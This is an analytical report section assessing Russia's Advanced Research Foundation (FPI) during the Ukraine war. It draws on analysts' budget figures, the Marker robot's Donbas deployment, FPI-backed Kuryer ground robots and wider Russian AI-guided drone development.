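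## The war in Ukraine as a test of FPI, 2022 to 2026

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, analysts judged FPI's systems mostly by announcements, exhibitions and reported trials. Afterwards, they could apply a harder test by looking for those systems at the front. The war also made FPI's work more difficult, because sanctions cut Russian laboratories off from foreign chips and research partners, and many skilled people left the country.

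### The reassessments of 2022 and 2023

Bendett lowered his expectations within two months of the invasion. In *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Boom May Not Survive the War* (Bendett 2022), he argued that sanctions and brain drain had already had a massive impact on the high-tech economy, and that the effects might linger for years. The warning concerned the whole high-tech economy, but it fits FPI closely because FPI recruits mostly young specialists, who are probably the most able to find work abroad.

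In September 2022, CNA's Russia analysts revisited their 2021 study in a short paper, *A Year's Reflection*, which gives their impressions without sources and does not mention FPI. They called the outlook for Russian AI and autonomy "bleak". They had already thought a technological breakout unlikely in 2021, and they now believed that sanctions and emigration had made it even less likely.

They noted that Russia was using demining robots only piecemeal and lacked combat ground robots and autonomous vehicles at sea. Five of the eight FPI systems in CNA's 2021 table were ground or underwater vehicles, so these gaps were largely in fields where FPI had been working for years. The gaps are stronger evidence about the ground robots than about a submersible like Vityaz, which had no obvious use in a land war.

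The analysts also found no sign in open sources that Russia was using AI in Ukraine, though they acknowledged that AI is hard to spot from the outside. They did see soldiers flying Chinese DJI Mavic quadcopters, often supplied by volunteers who also trained the operators. These commercial drones were the army's most visible innovation in the first months of the war, even though FPI had spent a decade on technology for future wars.

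Meanwhile, the Defence Ministry was tightening its control of military AI. In August 2022 it announced that it had officially created the AI department it had been planning since 2021. CNA's analysts expected the department to oversee existing military AI research, but they did not say whether this would include work at FPI, which is outside the ministry.

In the 2023 study of Russian defence AI, Zysk lists FPI among the key institutions and names Marker and an unmanned tank, Udar, among its main programmes. The most useful part is the budget figures, which continue past 2014. The government had planned to give FPI 4.5 billion roubles a year in 2015 and 2016 but cut its budget by 10% instead. The budget was then supposed to hold steady in 2017 and 2018, but fell from 3.8 billion to 3.4 billion. Later ambitions to increase it significantly were not funded.

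FPI's budget in roubles was about the same in 2018 as in 2014, despite years of high inflation. The rouble had also lost almost half its value against the dollar, so the budget was worth only about $55 million. DARPA received around $3.8 billion in 2022, roughly 70 times as much. Although these figures are for different years, the gap had clearly widened since 2014, when DARPA's budget was 28 times FPI's.

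The figures also show that FPI spread its money thinly. If its budget in 2020 was still about 3.4 billion roubles, its 40 projects received 85 million each on average, or less once FPI had paid its own costs. A single project at the ceiling of 2 billion roubles over three years would have taken about a fifth of the annual budget, so very few projects can have been near that size.

Zysk's main doubts concern Russian defence AI in general. Zysk describes a system in which the state provides most of the money, officials may choose projects for political reasons, and corruption and weak intellectual property rights discourage new ideas. In December 2022 the government cut its planned spending on AI from 56.8 billion roubles over four years to 24.6 billion for the period up to 2030. Zysk sees a "high degree of uncertainty" about whether Russia can adopt military AI broadly in the short or medium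 term, but does not think this justifies dismissing its ambitions.

CNA's analysts and Zysk were describing a country with less money, fewer specialists and worse access to chips, and did not say that FPI's research had failed. FPI could have done good work in these conditions and still have found nobody able to manufacture the result.

### Marker goes to Donbas

Marker, FPI's experimental ground robot, received the most publicity of any FPI project during the war. Rogozin was behind the publicity. He had left Roscosmos and reappeared in eastern Ukraine as head of the Tsar's Wolves, a group of military advisers. In January 2023, according to the defence news site Army Recognition, he wrote on Telegram that Marker would undergo a "baptism of fire" in Donbas. At the end of the month he told TASS that Android Technology, FPI's partner on the project, had loaded four Markers for shipment.

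On 2 February Rogozin announced that the first four robots had arrived. Ukrainska Pravda's *Former head of Russian Space Corporation sends Russian combat "robots" to Donbas* (2023) quotes his message, in which he said that his team was starting to load images of targets, work out how the robots would fight as a group, and install anti-tank weapons. By his own account, the robots arrived without the data, methods or weapons they would need to fight tanks. The video accompanying his message showed only two vehicles coming off trucks.

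Most of the expert reaction in the West came from one person, Bendett. He told Task & Purpose that Marker had always been presented as a proof of concept, so deploying it "raises more questions than answers" (Hauptman, 2023, *Russia Says It Will Fast-Track Testing of Tank-Killing Robot in Ukraine*). Only five Markers existed, so sending four to a war zone put most of the research programme's vehicles at risk. In Popular Science's *Russia's robot tanklet is being pitched as an anti-armor tool*, Bendett saw "a significant PR element" and thought scouting was a more plausible use for Marker than fighting Abrams and Leopard tanks.

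He gave his reasons in *Bureaucrat's Gambit*, a February 2023 Modern War Institute article. The scout version of Marker carries a drone on a cable that supplies power, so it can stay up for a long time, and replaces the radio link, which makes it harder to jam. Rogozin claimed that the drone's view would reach 15 to 20 kilometres from a height of 150 metres. The Russian army had long complained of poor reconnaissance at about that range, and Marker could provide it while parked behind a wall.

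Bendett was much more doubtful about the armed version. Ukrainian drones watched the front constantly and would probably find the robot. If it broke down, soldiers might have to recover it, which would defeat the purpose of sending a robot. He thought it might work as a dug-in gun or missile platform. It was unclear whether Marker would choose targets itself, propose them to an operator, or run by remote control.

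He concluded that the deployment might owe more to "a crafty former bureaucrat with the right connections" than to a real combat test by the Defence Ministry, and he expected it to have little effect on the fighting. He also pointed out that other Russian combat robots, including FPI's Nerekhta, had not been seen. Zysk's study, though, mentions a plan to introduce Nerekhta to the ground forces for "experimental military service".

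No good public evidence shows that Marker was ever used in combat. Rogozin had every reason to publicise a success such as a destroyed tank, and could easily have done so. Marker may still have been tested quietly behind the lines, and the engineers may have learned something from it.

The episode is a poor test of FPI's research, because FPI designed Marker as a test bed and Rogozin's group seems to have arranged the trip with the manufacturer. It tests FPI's publicity more fairly, because FPI had called Marker a "soldier's assistant on the battlefield" and the army still had no regular use for it a year into a war that was killing very large numbers of soldiers.

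### The ground robots that reached the front

Russia eventually sent ground robots to Ukraine in quantity, and FPI apparently helped pay for some of them. The evidence is an April 2026 study by StateWatch, a Kyiv think tank, summarised in Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia's growing combat ground robot fleet*. StateWatch identified 32 models of Russian ground robot and confirmed that at least 20 had been used in combat. It described the pre-war generation as mainly for demonstration, and the armed Uran-9 had not appeared at the front.

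The most widely deployed model is the Kuryer, a tracked, remote-controlled vehicle that can carry up to 200 kilograms at up to 35 kilometres an hour. Engineers from Buryatia in Siberia began work on it in early 2024 with support from military bloggers. The Kulibin Club, part of the pro-government Narodny Front movement, then took up the project. According to Defence Blog, the club connects small groups of inventors with FPI funding, and the same arrangement supported the Omich, a robot from a military engineering institute in Omsk that Russian forces also use.

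The Kuryer is the best evidence so far that FPI's money helped to equip troops. At least 50 Kuryers were reportedly in the combat zone by late 2024, and the manufacturer has since built hundreds. That is far more than any of the eight systems in CNA's table had achieved by 2021.

But the evidence is second-hand, and the article does not say how much FPI paid or when. The engineers had started the Kuryer before the club became involved, so FPI may have sped up a project that would have gone ahead anyway. The robot is also very different from the high-risk research that the 2012 law describes. Its operator steers it by radio from 3 to 10 kilometres away, and nothing in the account suggests that it uses AI. FPI's clearest wartime success seems to have come from backing a simple machine that soldiers needed immediately.

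Russia's use of ground robots was still modest. Defence minister Andrei Belousov said that Russian forces received "several hundred" unmanned ground systems in 2024, with about ten times as many planned for 2025. Defence Blog puts the robots' share of Russian military logistics at only about 0.2%.

### Who built Russia's wartime AI

CNA's finding that Russia was not visibly using AI in Ukraine was soon out of date. Bendett wrote for CNAS in May 2024 that the Russian military was adding AI to loitering munitions (drones that wait over an area and then crash into a target), other drones and some ground robots. According to Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed*, the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed drone with a camera, an AI module and a radio link was in June 2025. In October 2025 Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a strike drone that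 can find and select its own targets.

Much of this work began outside the institutions that CNA mapped in 2021. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a CSIS study, draws on official documents, more than 150 Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. It describes a recurring pattern in which civilian engineers and volunteers build something in a "garage" and try it at the front, and the state then pays to standardise and mass-produce what works. Bondar finds that AI has done best in companies that sell to both civilian and military customers, because they have more data and can keep retraining their software.

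This is almost the opposite of FPI's planned, laboratory-based method. The Kuryer followed the newer pattern, and FPI was one of its funders. Bondar's executive summary does not mention FPI.

*Russia's AI industry fuels the war*, published in October 2026 by the Ukrainian think tank Kontur, has the fullest list of the organisations involved. It identifies 106 companies and institutions, including 34 developers of AI for drones, ground robots and weapons and 12 universities and research institutes. Universities supply computer vision and navigation that works without satellites. Rostec companies make microelectronics, radar sensors and cameras. They are also working on drone swarms, though Kontur has recorded no practical use of these.

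Kontur also covers 11 state funds and accelerators. Its summary gives five examples of channels for state money: Skolkovo, the NTI Foundation, ERA, the Moscow Innovation Cluster and Rusnano. FPI could be one of the others, but it was evidently not considered one of the most important to mention.

In *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons", 2026), the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian open-source research group, traced some of the people involved. In 2023 a co-founder of the drone maker Albatros told the Defence Ministry about talks with a software team led by Stanislav Ashmanov on a guidance system for small attack drones. Dmitry Gavrilov, a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, spoke in 2022 about navigation without GPS and later appeared on patents for recognising military equipment and guiding aircraft.

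Molfar's technical comparison helps explain why small teams could do this. The optical guidance unit in Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile comes from a specialised state-sector institute. It feeds an onboard control system with a 1980s-type processor, in a block weighing about 20 kilograms. A module called Susanin now does visual navigation for the Geran-4 and Geran-5 attack drones and the cheaper Molniya, using a credit-card-sized computer about as powerful as a Raspberry Pi 4. When the hardware costs so little, developers have less need for a state foundation to fund expensive, risky projects.

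More advanced targeting needs better chips, and these are mostly foreign. Bondar counted 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian unmanned systems and found that over half came from companies headquartered in the United States. On 6 July 2026, a drone strike in Zaporizhzhia killed three civilians. Meduza's *Forget 'The Terminator'* (2026) cites Ukrainian investigators, quoted in The New York Times, who concluded that a commercial Nvidia minicomputer had guided the drone and that no human had picked the final target. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, attributes the drone's development to heavy Russian investment in narrow military uses of AI rather than general-purpose models.

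Analysts disagree about how autonomous the drones are. Bondar thinks the V2U is probably fully autonomous, because captured examples lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. Kontur, writing after the Zaporizhzhia strike, says no fully autonomous Russian drone is yet known and describes the V2U as having elements of autonomy. The disagreement makes little difference to an assessment of FPI, because both accounts describe drones that depend on imported electronics, and neither traces the V2U to an FPI project.

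Anna Nadibaidze, a researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, discussed the strike on the Meduza podcast in November 2026. Nadibaidze argued that Russia trails Ukraine in military AI but that this does not make it less of a threat, and described how Russian developers obtain Western chips and chatbots despite sanctions. The interview also covered Svod, a system that helps commanders make decisions. Meduza's description of the episode does not mention FPI.

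The Defence Ministry has taken over another resource that AI developers need. In October 2026 it announced a service that gives them processed combat drone video for training neural networks. The state outlet Sputnik, in *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), reported that more than 40 organisations had joined but did not name them, so FPI or its laboratories could be among them. The ministry owns the footage and decides who may use it, which probably gives it more influence over military AI than FPI has through its grants.

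### Why FPI's absence is weak evidence

FPI rarely appears in these accounts of wartime AI, but this does not show that it contributed nothing. One reason is that a guidance project funded by FPI in 2022 would now be a military secret. FPI would also have good reason to keep quiet about it, since Western governments use published research to decide whom to sanction.

FPI's early-stage work could also be hidden in other developers' products, as it could have been in CNA's 2021 table. Its engineers might also have taken their knowledge to other employers.

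The studies' methods also make FPI harder to see. Researchers who take drones apart, search company registers or follow patents will find manufacturers and inventors much more easily than the bodies that funded them. FPI's money reached the developers of the Kuryer, for example, through a volunteer club, so a list of manufacturers would have missed the connection. This explanation is weaker for Kontur's study, which did look at funders.

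All of this makes it difficult to say how much FPI did, but it gives no reason to think that FPI did a lot. Before the war, FPI publicised its work eagerly, and analysts could easily name its projects and partners. If FPI had been the main source of Russia's wartime AI, some of those partners would probably have appeared repeatedly in the 2026 studies, with FPI credited for helping them.

### FPI since 2023

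No FPI budget, project list or reliable account of its leadership for 2025 or 2026 has come to light. The latest annual budget figure is Zysk's for 2018, and FPI's own totals for intellectual property stop at 2023.

FPI was almost certainly still funding projects in 2024. Work on the Kuryer began only that year, so any FPI money for it must have come then or later. It is unclear whether small grants to inventors are now a large part of FPI's work or a sideline to its laboratories.

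The specialists who once followed FPI closely have also written less about it. Bendett's last clear judgement on one of its projects seems to be his February 2023 article on Marker. His 2024 CNAS paper emphasises a centralised state approach and closer military-civilian cooperation. Russia now has a national robotics programme worth 300 billion roubles up to 2030, according to Defence Blog. That is almost 90 times FPI's 2018 budget. Whether FPI will receive any of it is not publicly known.
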